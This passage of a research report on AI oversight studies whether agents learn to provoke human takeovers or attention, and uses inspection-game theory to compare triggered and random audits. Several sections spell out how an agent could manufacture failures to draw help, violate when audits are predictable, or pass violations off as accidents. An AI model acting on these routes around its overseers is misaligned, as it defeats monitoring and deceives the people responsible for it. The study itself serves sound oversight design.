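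Most later work has not retested whether agents learn to provoke takeovers, because it includes a safeguard against this from the start. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024) keeps a mechanism for minimising takeovers, and *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, penalises the steps just before a takeover.

### Agents that depend on help without seeking it

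An agent can also come to need its supervisor without doing anything to make it intervene. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* using a shield, a program that blocks dangerous actions and lets the agent choose among the rest. Their agents played a two-player version of *Snake*, in which a player can win by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. Before each crossing, the shield calculated the risk of a collision over the next several moves and blocked the risky directions.

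The researchers trained one agent with the shield and another without it, then had each play 1,000 games with the shield on and 1,000 with it off. With the shield on, the two were almost equal, winning 906 and 913 games. With it off, the agent trained without the shield won 870 games, but the agent trained with it won only 698.

The shielded agent had never experienced the collisions the shield prevented, so nothing in its training taught it to rate dangerous moves below safe ones. It also had no obvious incentive to trigger the shield, since a blocked move brought no reward and left it with fewer options. Könighofer and colleagues then deducted 100 points each time the shield blocked an action. Without the shield, agents trained with this penalty won 776 or 741 games, depending on how strict the shield had been in training. The penalty helped, but they still did worse than the agent that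 had learned from its own crashes.

The learner in EGPO was in a similar position, because the switch blocked every action the expert rejected. Without the cap, the learner could have proposed a hard turn at every step and the car would never have left the road. The car might have driven towards the boundary simply because it was carrying out such proposals with no expert to replace them.

### Provocation or bad steering?

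Test scores can't distinguish these explanations. In a small experiment on a single map, Peng and colleagues trained a program only to copy 15,000 steps of human driving. It had no takeovers to seek, yet it scored almost the same as the uncapped EGPO learner. Its return was 33, its success rate was zero, and like the uncapped learner it had about one safety violation per drive. The two sets of tests used different roads, so the comparison is inexact, but it shows that a program can get this result just by driving badly.

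The intervention cost discourages takeovers and also gives the learner information about which of its actions were bad. Peng and colleagues showed how useful this information is by setting the driving reward to zero throughout training. Takeovers then earned the learner no credit for progress, only a cost, and it still reached its destination 79% of the time. So when the team removed the cap in the other ablation, they removed a useful training signal along with the deterrent.

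Even so, the missing information can't explain the whole collapse. The uncapped learner still had the driving reward, which is enough to learn from: a program using the same basic algorithm, with that reward, collision penalties and no expert, had a success rate of 0.68. The uncapped learner did far worse, even though it could also learn from the expert's driving. The takeovers were therefore harming it, through provocation, dependence or both. This argument doesn't apply to HACO, which has no driving reward.

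The theory in the previous section gives a reason to doubt the simplest version of provocation. Peng and colleagues record the action the car carried out, and their updates use the learner's own choice of next action. In principle, the learner should therefore ignore takeovers, much as Virtual Sarsa does.

But the conditions for that result don't hold here, because the learner's neural network has to estimate the value of actions the expert always rejects. Near the trigger, many of the examples it estimates from show the expert driving well. If those examples make the estimate too high, a hard turn towards the edge can be rated as highly as the expert's response to it. The learner would then choose bad actions because of what the expert did next, which is provocation in the sense used here. If the estimate is wrong for some unrelated reason, the result is only bad steering. The extra term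 for the expert's actions was supposed to prevent such mistakes, but the published results do not show whether it worked once the cap was removed.

### Paying a robot for takeovers

More direct evidence comes from robot arms. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) did the opposite of Peng and colleagues and gave the learner a bonus for every takeover step. They reasoned that even a clumsy human correction points towards behaviour worth exploring. But the robot may also learn to value whatever made the human step in.

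They dealt with this by using two value estimates. A "task critic" learns only from success at the task. An "optimistic critic" adds the bonus for the current step but uses the task critic's estimate for everything after it. The bonus therefore counts at the takeover and does not spread to earlier steps. In the three-step driving example from the previous section, the edge would get its bonus of 5, but the estimate for leaving the middle of the road would remain at zero.

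The researchers then merged the two critics into one and varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulated tasks. The success rate barely changed over this range with separate critics, but with a single critic it fell as the bonus rose, and training failed at the highest values. Teegavarapu and colleagues explain that a single critic credits the bonus to earlier actions, which reinforces the ones that triggered the takeover.

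This is better evidence than the driving ablations in one important way, because only the size of the bonus changed here, whereas removing the intervention cost in EGPO took away information. A robot that was incapable of the task should have failed at every bonus size.

The experiment still doesn't show that a robot learned to provoke takeovers, because the published comparison gives success rates, not how often the robot caused takeovers. The bonus is also artificial, whereas the learner drivers were supposedly seeking the benefits of good driving. The supervisor was a simulated human who usually stepped in when the robot had made little progress over its recent steps. The team built this model after watching eight people supervise robots and finding that they reacted more to stalling than to single bad moves. A robot that had learned to provoke takeovers would therefore presumably do so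 by stalling rather than by doing anything dangerous.

Other results from the same study conflict with the argument about EGPO, which implies that a learner will run into trouble if takeovers carry no penalty. With the bonus set to zero, the method neither rewards nor penalizes takeovers, yet in a test with a two-armed robot it picked up a test tube and poured out its contents in 30% of trials. The version with a bonus and separate critics succeeded in 70%, with fewer human interventions. So a learner can avoid collapse without a penalty for takeovers, and can even be rewarded for them without coming to depend on them.

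Two things probably explain the difference from driving. The robots earned reward only for completing the task, while the cars earned it for every metre of progress, including metres the expert drove. Training also pushed the robots directly to imitate the human's corrections, and a robot that can make the correction itself has less to gain from a takeover.

### How to tell them apart

The easiest check would use data that the EGPO experiments should already have produced. Peng and colleagues tested their learners without the expert after every training iteration, but their table gives only a final score for the uncapped version. If success first rose and then fell to zero while takeovers increased, the learner had been able to steer and stopped doing so, which would be strong evidence against simple inability. If success never rose above zero, the result would be less informative, because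 the learner might have learned to provoke takeovers before it learned anything else.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind in a robot that receives automatic corrections, which normally stop after early training. When the researchers continued the corrections to the end of training, performance peaked at about 19,500 steps and then declined. They suggest that the robot came to rely too heavily on the corrections, but also that the system may have mistaken small movements for being stuck and intervened unnecessarily. So a rise and fall would not be enough either, unless the records also showed that the interventions responded to real mistakes.

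A stronger test would give the learner an input that shows whether the expert is on duty. Researchers could train an uncapped learner with the expert on duty in half of its drives, and compare the actions it proposes on the same stretch of road with and without the expert. A learner that provokes takeovers would propose bad actions when the expert is on duty and keep to its lane otherwise, while one that can't steer would propose bad actions in both conditions. The roads would have to be difficult enough for the expert's help to be worth having.

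Even a clear difference wouldn't explain why the learner behaves differently when the expert is there. The learner might be seeking the expert's good driving, or it might have become careless because its mistakes no longer have consequences. Researchers could test this by varying how much a takeover helps the learner without changing what triggers it. Peng and colleagues already had weaker experts, with success rates of 60% and 30%, but used them only to train learners with the cap in place. If an uncapped learner proposes fewer bad actions when paired with weaker experts, it is responding to the quality of the rescue. A learner that was only careless would have no reason to change, as long as even the weakest expert kept it from crashing.

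## Do people pay more attention to an agent that misbehaves?

People may pay more attention to an agent that misbehaves, but the evidence is thin and suggests that any extra attention fades quickly. In the driving experiments, where agents probably learned to provoke takeovers, the instructor's attention hardly mattered because their whole job was to step in. Most people who oversee an AI system have more choice. They might ignore a failure, fix it and move on, or start checking everything, and the agent gains from causing the failure only if their response helps it.

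### A Tetris agent that played worse when ignored

The most direct test is *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012). Students taught a program to play Tetris by pressing one key to reward a move and another to punish it. The program learned to predict how its trainer would rate each possible placement of a piece, and normally chose the one with the highest predicted rating. Knox and colleagues wanted to know whether trainers would respond more often if the program played worse whenever they stopped giving feedback.

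They assigned people at random to three groups:

- In the greedy group (19 people), the program always chose the placement it rated best.
- In the reactive group (30 people), it tracked how often its trainer had recently given feedback, and became more likely to choose a poor placement as that frequency fell.
- In the yoked group (30 people), it followed the same rule but used the feedback record of a matched trainer from the reactive group.

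In the measure of recent feedback, each move counted only a fifth as much as the next, so if a trainer who had been responding to every move skipped one, the measure fell from 1 to 0.2. The program then drew its next placement from five candidates, ranging from its highest-rated to its lowest-rated.

Without the yoked group, a difference between the other two groups would have been hard to interpret. Trainers might respond more to a reactive program just because it makes more bad moves to punish. A yoked program also made deliberate bad moves, but their timing did not depend on its own trainer's silence. If reactive programs got more feedback than yoked ones, it would mean that people respond more to bad play when it follows their own inattention.

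In the full sample, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The misbehaving programs also learned worse. Knox and colleagues froze what each program had learned and had it play 20 games using only its best-rated moves, so deliberate mistakes did not count against it. The greedy programs still cleared more lines than the reactive ones (p = 0.015) and the yoked ones (p = 0.024). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were the same, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

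Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons why the learning was worse. Feedback on bad moves mostly teaches a program to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, which does little to help it find the best one. The trainers may also have become frustrated and given poorer feedback.

### Only the successful trainers

Many of the programs never learned to play well. In one late test, 23 of the 79 cleared at most one line per game, while 47 cleared more than 100. If a program plays badly anyway, its trainer is unlikely to notice when it makes a bad move on purpose. Knox and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only trainers whose programs consistently cleared more than 10 lines, and excluded the first 160 moves.

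This left 16 people in the greedy group and 10 in each of the others. The reactive programs now received the most feedback, but the difference from the greedy group was significant only at p < 0.1. Knox and colleagues don't report a significance test comparing the reactive and yoked groups, which would show whether the timing mattered.

The selection of trainers may also have created the difference. A trainer in the reactive group had to produce a good player despite the program's deliberate mistakes, and the researchers dropped anyone whose matched partner had failed. They kept 16 of 19 trainers in the greedy group but only 10 of 30 in the reactive group. Those ten could have been unusually diligent people who would have given any program a lot of feedback.

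Later papers tend to leave out these problems. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) says Knox's team found that an agent can elicit more feedback by behaving worse, but does not mention that the full sample showed no significant difference. The original paper encourages this reading, since its discussion claims to establish "the first causal connection between misbehavior and teacher attention".

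The experiment also tests only how people respond to misbehaviour. Knox and colleagues programmed the misbehaviour, so no agent learned that playing badly brought feedback. Training an agent to clear lines would not have reinforced the misbehaviour either, because the misbehaving programs ended up playing worse.

### Getting attention without failing

An agent can also draw more feedback by showing people how it is doing. Li, Whiteson, Knox and colleagues (2015) tested this with the same kind of Tetris program in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*. Their 51 volunteers could train a program as often as they liked over seven days. A control group of 16 saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of the lines the program had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a chart of how uncertain it was about each move. The program counted as uncertain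 when the board was unlike those on which it had already received feedback.

| Display | Extra feedback compared with the control group | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | – | 926.5 |
| Progress chart | 1.7 times more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty chart | 3.9 times more | 645.1 |

Both increases in feedback were statistically significant, but the differences in play were not (p = 0.27 for the progress chart and 0.24 for the uncertainty chart), so the ranking in the last column could be due to chance.

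Even so, the agents that received the most feedback played the worst. Li, Whiteson and colleagues suspected that people were pressing keys to bring the uncertainty bar down, whether or not they had an opinion about the move. To test this, they took the control group's training data and added random feedback to a quarter of the moves that had received none. Agents trained on the altered data played about as badly as those in the uncertainty group. An agent that attracts more attention may therefore receive less useful feedback.

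Both displays got a clearer response from trainers than deliberate bad play had, and neither required the program to play badly. An agent that can show its progress or ask for help has less reason to fail on purpose, as long as people respond to the display and using it doesn't lower the agent's reward.

### Bad behaviour lowers the bar

Misbehaviour can also change how people rate what comes next. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and the dog behaved accordingly on its first two walks. On the third walk, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

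Workers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, and their ratings depended on how the dog had behaved earlier. The same first step of the third walk earned praise, averaging 9.8, from workers who had been training a bad dog, but punishment from those with an alright dog (−18.3) or a good one (−10.8).

This suggests that an agent could gain from misbehaving even if it gets no more attention. An agent that treats ratings as reward could behave badly, improve a little and collect praise for the improvement. It would gain only if the praise outweighed the punishment for the bad behaviour, which the experiment did not test because the dogs followed a script. But MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that treated human feedback as ordinary reward fell into loops of behaviour that kept earning them reward.

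### Visible failures in a coding agent

Today, people are more likely to supervise a coding agent than a Tetris program. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied whether a failure that such users can see makes them more careful with the next piece of work. Each of 36 participants used an agent to complete six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. Every round contained one task of each kind:

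- The agent's code was correct and passed the automatic checks.
- The code had a silent defect, which the checks missed. In a billing task, for example, it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.
- The code failed visibly, with a comment that pointed out the problem.

The order of the three kinds varied between participants, but each participant got the same order in both rounds. Participants could read, edit and test the code, and they were warned in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. After the first round they saw how their solutions had done.

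Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They rarely suspected that they had missed one, and in 34 of the 43 misses they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure might help by giving them a reason to doubt code that otherwise looks fine.

Overall, a visible failure made no measurable difference to how much attention participants paid. They caught 38.9% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. They did not spend significantly longer on the later ones either.

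The researchers then divided the later defects by timing. When the silent defect came straight after the visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11 (p = 0.046). The difference remained after an adjustment for how hard each task was. (These counts add up to 13 catches, whereas the 40% figure implies 14, so one of them is probably slightly wrong.)

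Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as a burst of attention that fades after a single success, but they call the evidence only suggestive, partly because just six people had a correct task in between. That group's 9% catch rate is also oddly low. If a visible failure raised vigilance and the effect then wore off, the catch rate should return to about 39%, its level before the failure. The much lower rate suggests that chance or differences in skill played a part. Skill mattered in the study as a whole, where beginners caught 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers caught 57%. The rise from 39% to 50% straight after a failure is also small for a sample of this size.

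The "before" figure isn't a clean baseline either, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first. Catches rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the rise, but one participant reported checking more thoroughly after learning that a solution they had thought was fine had failed. People may therefore stay careful for longer after learning that they missed a defect than after noticing a failure and fixing it at once.

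### How long would a manufactured failure hold attention?

If one correct task is enough to end the effect, an agent that needed constant close attention would have to fail repeatedly. In the earlier model, a short response reduces A, the value of attention, but the agent still loses as much from each incident. Most agents would then lose more from the failures than they gained.

But an agent may need help only occasionally. If one task in ten is too hard for it, a small failure just before that task could bring in a person at the right moment, and it would not matter that the person later lost interest. In the driving experiments, the benefit came within the same drive, so people did not need to stay vigilant for long.

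Closer attention encourages an agent to cause visible failures only if the attention also helps the agent. If it leads a user to find and repair a silent defect, an agent rewarded for the final program would gain, and so have a reason to cause visible failures. But an agent rewarded for how good its own code looks to the user would lose, because the user would see a mistake that would otherwise have passed, so it would have a reason to avoid visible failures.

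Repeated failures may also lose their effect, even before reviewers tire. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a study of robots that help with physical care, people's trust in a bathing robot fell when it began making errors, then returned almost to its original level although the errors continued. Trust can take longer to recover after a single breach. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), with 19 people per group, trust had only partly recovered several interactions later, unless the robot had explained itself. However, these studies measured trust, and people may check a robot closely even if they rate it highly.

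Experienced users of AI agents seem fairly relaxed about failures they have already lived through. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 73 of them were shown descriptions of failures. On a five-point scale, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious than those who only thought it plausible, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. This may be partly because people who were badly hurt by a failure stopped using agents, so they were not in the study.

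Participants often responded to a failure without watching the agent more closely afterwards. The most common long-term change was rewriting the agent's instructions, which accounted for 36% of the changes described by people who had experienced a failure. Others restricted what the agent could do without asking, or began checking its work by hand. One participant now reads every code change before accepting it, which is the kind of lasting attention an agent might gain by manufacturing a failure. Writing new instructions takes a few minutes, after which the user can go back to ignoring the agent. Tighter permissions could leave the agent worse off than before it failed.

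AI overseers may keep checking more for longer after a failure. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), language models played a survival game in which checking a teammate's answer cost a coin and acting on a wrong answer could be fatal. Claude Opus 4.6 made about 1.3 checks per game with a teammate that was always right. When the teammate failed in the first game and was right from then on, the model averaged 2.1 checks per game over the next ten. The extra checking declined only gradually.

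Claude Sonnet 4.6 also checked the unreliable teammate more when its failures came close together. It aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate after two failures in a row, but only 24% after two failures far apart, about the same as after one failure. Chen scripted the teammate, so it had no opportunity to exploit this. But if other AI overseers behave the same way, an agent that benefits from their checks would get more of them by causing failures close together.

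## What do inspection games say about triggered and random audits?

In theory, random audits can deter misbehaviour without giving an agent a reason to seek them. Triggered audits can encourage misbehaviour if the agent gains enough from an inspection, but most of the theory omits this case because it assumes that inspections are unwelcome.

In the previous section's experiments, people responded to failures as they saw fit. In an inspection game, the overseer chooses when to look, and the agent takes this into account in deciding how to behave. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace these models to arms-control problems of the 1960s. Researchers have since applied them to auditing, insurance and pollution control.

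### The basic game

An agent decides whether to break a rule, and at the same time an inspector decides whether to inspect. An inspection always reveals a violation if there is one. Suppose an undetected violation earns the agent 2. If the inspector catches it, the agent loses that gain and pays a fine of 6. Each inspection costs the inspector 1, and catching a violation earns the inspector 5.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
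|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | Agent −6, inspector 4 | Agent 2, inspector 0 |
| Agent complies | Agent 0, inspector −1 | Agent 0, inspector 0 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the agent always violated, the inspector would always inspect, so the agent would do better to comply. The inspector would then stop inspecting, and the agent would go back to violating. The game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, is mixed, meaning that both sides choose at random with fixed probabilities.

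Each side's probability has to leave the other side indifferent, since otherwise the other side would stop randomising. If the inspector inspects with probability y, the agent earns 2(1 − y) − 6y on average by violating and 0 by complying. These are equal when y = 2/8, or one quarter. For any gain b and fine f, the inspection rate that leaves the agent indifferent is b / (b + f).

If the agent violates with probability x, each inspection earns the inspector 5x − 1 on average, which is zero when x is 1/5. In general, the violation rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the same two results in slightly different notation. (They let the offender keep the gain, so the fine of 6 here corresponds to a penalty of 8 in their version.)

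### Why heavier fines may not reduce violations

Raising the fine from 6 to 18 lowers the equilibrium inspection rate from 25% to 10%, but the agent still violates 20% of the time. If violations became rarer, inspections would cost more than they brought in, and the inspector would cut back until violating was worthwhile again. The heavier fine therefore only reduces the inspector's work. Lowering the cost of inspections does reduce violations. Halving it to 0.5 halves the violation rate to 10%.

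The political scientist George Tsebelis used this game to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating an opponent who reacts to you as a fixed risk, like the weather. A driver who treats the odds of getting caught as fixed makes this mistake, because the police adjust those odds to how many people speed.

In laboratory experiments reviewed in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), people followed the theory only partly. Heavier punishment led to less inspection, as the theory predicts, but it also affected offenders more than predicted.

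Ishikawa and Fontanari suggest one way fines could matter after all. They simulated populations of citizens and inspectors in which individuals copied more successful peers. In very large populations, violations and inspections cycle endlessly around the equilibrium. In smaller ones, chance eventually leaves everyone in a group doing the same thing, and violations were more likely to die out under heavy or very light fines than under medium ones.

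The fine stopped mattering when there were far fewer inspectors than citizens, which is probably the more realistic case for people overseeing AI agents. The outcome then depended on how common violations were at the start. If they were too rare to make inspections worthwhile, the whole population ended up violating. A small group of inspectors that finds few violations can give up quickly, leaving nobody to deter future ones.

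### When the agent wants an inspection

In the basic game, an agent that complies gets a payoff of 0 whether or not the inspector comes. But the learner drivers in earlier sections probably gained from their instructors' attention. This report therefore extends the game by adding an amount A to the agent's payoff whenever the inspector comes, whatever the agent has done.

Under random inspection at rate y, the two choices earn:

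- Violating: y(A − 6) + 2(1 − y)
- Complying: yA

The difference between them is 2 − 8y, so A cancels, as it did under random audits in the earlier model. Inspecting just over a quarter of the time still deters violations. A also cancels under a fixed schedule, such as a visit on the first of every month.

Under triggered inspection, A matters. Suppose the inspector comes with probability 0.9 after a violation and 0.05 otherwise:

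- Violating: 0.9(A − 6) + 0.1 × 2 = 0.9A − 5.2
- Complying: 0.05A

Violating is worthwhile for the agent when 0.85A exceeds 5.2, or when A is above about 6.1. This condition resembles the earlier one for causing an incident, except that the agent now gains from the violation itself and is fined only if the inspector catches it.

Whether a more accurate trigger helps depends on A. An agent that commits a violation gets A − 6 if it is caught and 2 if it isn't. If A is below 8, getting caught is the worse outcome, so a trigger that catches more violations makes violating less attractive. If A is above 8, the agent would rather be caught, so the same trigger makes violating more attractive.

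The fine also works only if the inspector can tell a violation from an accident. If the inspector mistakes a violation for an accident, the agent pays no fine and gets 0.9A + 0.2 from violating, compared with 0.05A from complying. Violating is then the better choice whenever A is zero or positive.

Inspections that the agent welcomes also end the cat-and-mouse pattern of the basic game. Suppose the inspector can only respond to the trigger or ignore it, and can't choose when to look in any other way. Once A is above 6.1, the agent does better by violating whether or not the inspector responds. Every alarm is then real, so each response earns the inspector 5, less 1 for inspecting. The agent always violates, the inspector always responds and has an excellent record of catches, and neither has a reason to change.

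### What commitment adds

In the basic game, the inspector decides each time whether to inspect. If the inspector can instead commit in advance to inspecting 26% of the time, and the agent believes it, violating loses the agent 0.08 on average, so it always complies. Inspecting one percentage point more often than in the basic game reduces violations from a fifth to zero.

Heavier fines help here too. With a fine of 18, inspecting just over 10% of the time is enough to prevent every violation. So the surprising result about fines depends on the inspector being free to stop inspecting when it is no longer worthwhile.

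Keeping the commitment is hard because the inspector pays for every inspection and never catches anyone. The inspector is tempted to save money by stopping, and an agent that expects this will start violating again. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) studies this problem for tax audits. In its model, a government can do as well as it would with full commitment by delegating audit policy to a manager whose pay depends in a simple way on public totals. It does worse if it keeps control of audit policy and commits itself directly to the same totals.

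A program that picks an AI system's sessions at random for review could provide some of this commitment, because it would keep picking sessions even after months without a finding. People would still have to read the selected sessions.

### Auditing what agents report

Many audits are triggered by what an agent says rather than what it does. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, modelled a firm that knows its own income and an investor who can learn it only through a costly audit. The two agree in advance how much the firm will pay and when the investor will audit it.

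Townsend began with contracts in which each possible report either always or never leads to an audit. Under his assumptions, the best contract of this kind looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed amount, and a report that it earned too little to pay triggers an audit. The firm wants this triggered audit when its income is low, because confirming the low income reduces what it owes. Insurance with a deductible works similarly, since the insurer checks only losses large enough to claim for.

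The firm cannot exploit this, because its income is a matter of chance and the audit reveals the true amount. An agent that can cause its own failures could produce a real one instead of falsely reporting one, and an audit that only confirms the failure would not stop it.

Townsend then showed that auditing every bad report can be wasteful. Suppose a firm earns either 100 or 20. It owes an investor 50 after a good year and 10 after a bad one, and it loses everything if an audit catches it lying. After a good year, the firm keeps 50 if it reports honestly. If it reports a bad year instead, and the investor audits bad reports with probability π, it keeps 90(1 − π) on average. Honesty is at least as good for the firm once π reaches 4/9, so the investor can skip more than half of the audits.

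These numbers are invented, but Townsend's proof follows the same logic. He starts from a contract that requires an audit of every bad report, then shows that auditing with a slightly lower probability still keeps the firm honest and saves part of the cost. He calls this result "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme", which is the scheme he studies in most of the paper.

Later work also often uses both reports and chance to choose whom to audit. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) consider a principal who divides a good among people who all want as much of it as possible. The principal can audit only some of them, and the best mechanism in the model includes random audits targeted according to what people report.

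Audits randomised in this way still depend on the firm's behaviour. In the example, the investor never audits a report of a good year and audits 44% of reports of a bad one. Suppose the auditor also tidies up the firm's accounts, which is worth A even to a firm that gets caught. Lying then earns 90(1 − π) + πA. If A is 30, the investor has to audit two-thirds of bad reports to keep the firm honest, and if A is above 50, even auditing all of them fails. The same concern applies to conditional investigation, where a manager investigates only if an easily observed signal, such as monthly output, is low, because a department that wants the investigators' help can let its output fall.

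### Should the audit rate respond to the reports as a whole?

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends this kind of model to a large population, such as applicants for a state benefit. Each person has a true category and reports one, and higher categories bring larger payments. The principal commits to an audit probability for each reported category and pays for every audit. If several patterns of behaviour are possible, the model assumes the one worst for the principal.

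In the simplest example, half the population belongs in a low category that pays 1 and half in a high category that pays 2. Falsely claiming the higher payment carries a penalty of 4 if an audit catches it. If the principal audits high claims with probability p, a low-category person who lies earns 2 − 4p on average, compared with 1 for telling the truth. Lying therefore earns less than telling the truth when p is above 1/4.

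At a rate of exactly 1/4, people are indifferent between lying and being honest, so in the worst case they all lie and the principal's payoff is 0.25. Just above 1/4, everyone is honest and the payoff jumps to nearly 1.875. There is no single best rate, because the principal can always raise the payoff slightly by moving closer to 1/4 without reaching it. An overseer who isn't sure of an agent's gains would be wise to stay well above the threshold.

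Das and colleagues then ask whether the principal does better by seeing everyone's reports before setting the audit rates. Such an adaptive policy could, for example, audit everyone if suspiciously many people claimed the highest payment. They prove that it does no better than rates fixed in advance, as long as no individual can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports and penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments.

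Triggers may still be useful despite this result, because under both kinds of policy a person's chance of an audit can depend on that person's own report. The result assumes that the principal knows how common each category is. For cases where these frequencies are unknown and keep changing, Das and colleagues offer a learning algorithm whose average shortfall, compared with the best fixed policy, shrinks over time.

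Two of their other findings are useful for setting an audit budget. First, raising penalties lets the principal audit less without changing how people behave, as the simple game with commitment also suggests. Second, the best policy sometimes tolerates lies. If nearly everyone belongs in the top category, catching the few who don't can cost more than it saves.

### When to inspect

An overseer with a fixed budget also has to decide how to space inspections. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) study a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality and a regulator who can learn the true quality only by inspecting. Inspections both motivate the firm and inform the regulator. Among policies that keep the firm working at full effort, they find that regular reviews are best if the regulator mainly wants information. If motivation matters more, the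 best policy is random inspection with a constant hazard rate, so an inspection is equally likely tomorrow however long ago the last one was.

With a yearly review, a firm that has just passed can neglect quality for months. That safe period disappears if an inspection is equally likely at any time, however recent the last one was. In an earlier draft, Varas and colleagues describe a practical version of the best policy, in which the regulator keeps one list of recently inspected firms and another of the rest, and picks firms to inspect at random from the second.

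Other models have different results. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) considers a worker on a long project who loses the job if an inspection finds them shirking. Regular inspections are best if effort mainly brings a breakthrough sooner, and random ones are best if it mainly delays a breakdown. This is because the worker's choices affect how they weigh an early punishment against a late one. Most safety work is meant to prevent breakdowns, so under this model, random inspections are probably better for AI systems.

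In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the overseer also wants the agent to admit when it has fallen out of compliance. The best arrangement is to hold regular inspections and suspend them while the agent reports a problem. A reported failure therefore leads to fewer inspections, whereas under failure-triggered oversight it leads to more. An agent that wanted inspections would have no reason to report false problems under this rule, although it might hide real ones.

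### Why the draw has to be unpredictable

Random audits deter violations only while the agent cannot predict when they will happen. In the basic game, if the inspector still inspects a quarter of the time but the agent knows which occasions the inspector has chosen, the agent will comply on those and violate on the rest. It then earns 1.5 per occasion on average and never pays a fine.

Partial knowledge also helps the agent. Suppose it can rule out an inspection on half of all occasions, for example because nobody reviews anything at night. It can safely violate on those occasions. All the inspections fall on the other half, where the rate is 50%, twice what is needed to deter it.

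An agent may also learn when it can violate safely by counting inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period while the agent keeps track of them. If there are two days and one inspection, and the fine is as large as the gain from an unseen violation, then by von Stengel's formula the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability one-third, and otherwise on the second. An even split would use up the inspection on the first day too often, leaving the agent free to violate on the second.

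If the inspector can commit to this schedule, the agent complies until the inspection is used, but it still gets a free day a third of the time. Drawing separately each day avoids this because the agent can't predict future inspections from past ones, but the inspector can no longer be sure how many inspections the budget will have to cover.

Both sides also have to trust the draw. Townsend imagined the parties using an urn whose odds they both knew. For an AI agent, it is safest to make the draw after the agent has acted, when there is nothing left for it to predict.

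### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues applied the inspection game to language models that learn both roles. A "solver" answers questions and an "auditor" decides which answers to check. In the simplest version of their model, the solver gains something from a misaligned answer, such as a convincing but false one, and its reward drops if an audit exposes it. The auditor earns a reward for catching such an answer, pays for each audit, and pays a further cost for auditing a good answer. The mixed equilibrium is:

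- Share of aligned answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + cost of a false positive)
- Audit rate = solver's gain from misalignment / drop in reward when caught

If the auditor gains 5 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses nothing more for a false positive, 80% of answers are aligned, as in the basic game. If the auditor loses a further 1 for each false positive, the share falls to 67%. Penalizing the auditor for false positives can therefore make solvers less honest. Penalties on the solver again change only the audit rate.

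The formula gives the point where the two sides would balance, but training does not generally lead them there. Each model shifts gradually towards whatever currently earns more reward. When most answers are good, auditing loses reward and the auditor does less of it, after which bad answers start to earn more again. Agarwal and colleagues would prefer a different outcome, with good answers and hardly any audits. That outcome is not an equilibrium, so they keep changing the rewards during training.

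They tested this on programming tasks with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model. One copy, the solver, wrote code or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, then wrote a test that a faulty program should fail, or declined to object. After each round of training, a controller scored the pair on separate tasks and chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round.

With the controller, the solver's hallucination rate (the share of all responses that contained incorrect code) fell from 61.9% to 28.6% over 80 rounds. The best comparison run, which kept the same rewards throughout, ended at 59.8%. On a separate benchmark of recent contest problems, the rate was 56.8% with the controller and 84% for a run with simple fixed rewards.

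Much of the improvement probably came from declining to answer. When the researchers prevented the trained solver from declining, 58% of its answers on the original tasks were wrong, not far below the initial hallucination rate (although the two figures are measured slightly differently). The solver chose well when to decline, since 86% of its forced answers to questions it would otherwise have declined were wrong. But it solved fewer contest problems overall than the run with simple fixed rewards.

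The controller may also not have found rewards that stayed better than the others. By the end, its estimates for the eight reward sets ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and the fixed set in the best comparison run was among the top three. Changing the rewards may have helped more than the choice of rewards did. A run that switched between the sets at random could test this. Agarwal and colleagues trained each main version only once, so luck may also have contributed.

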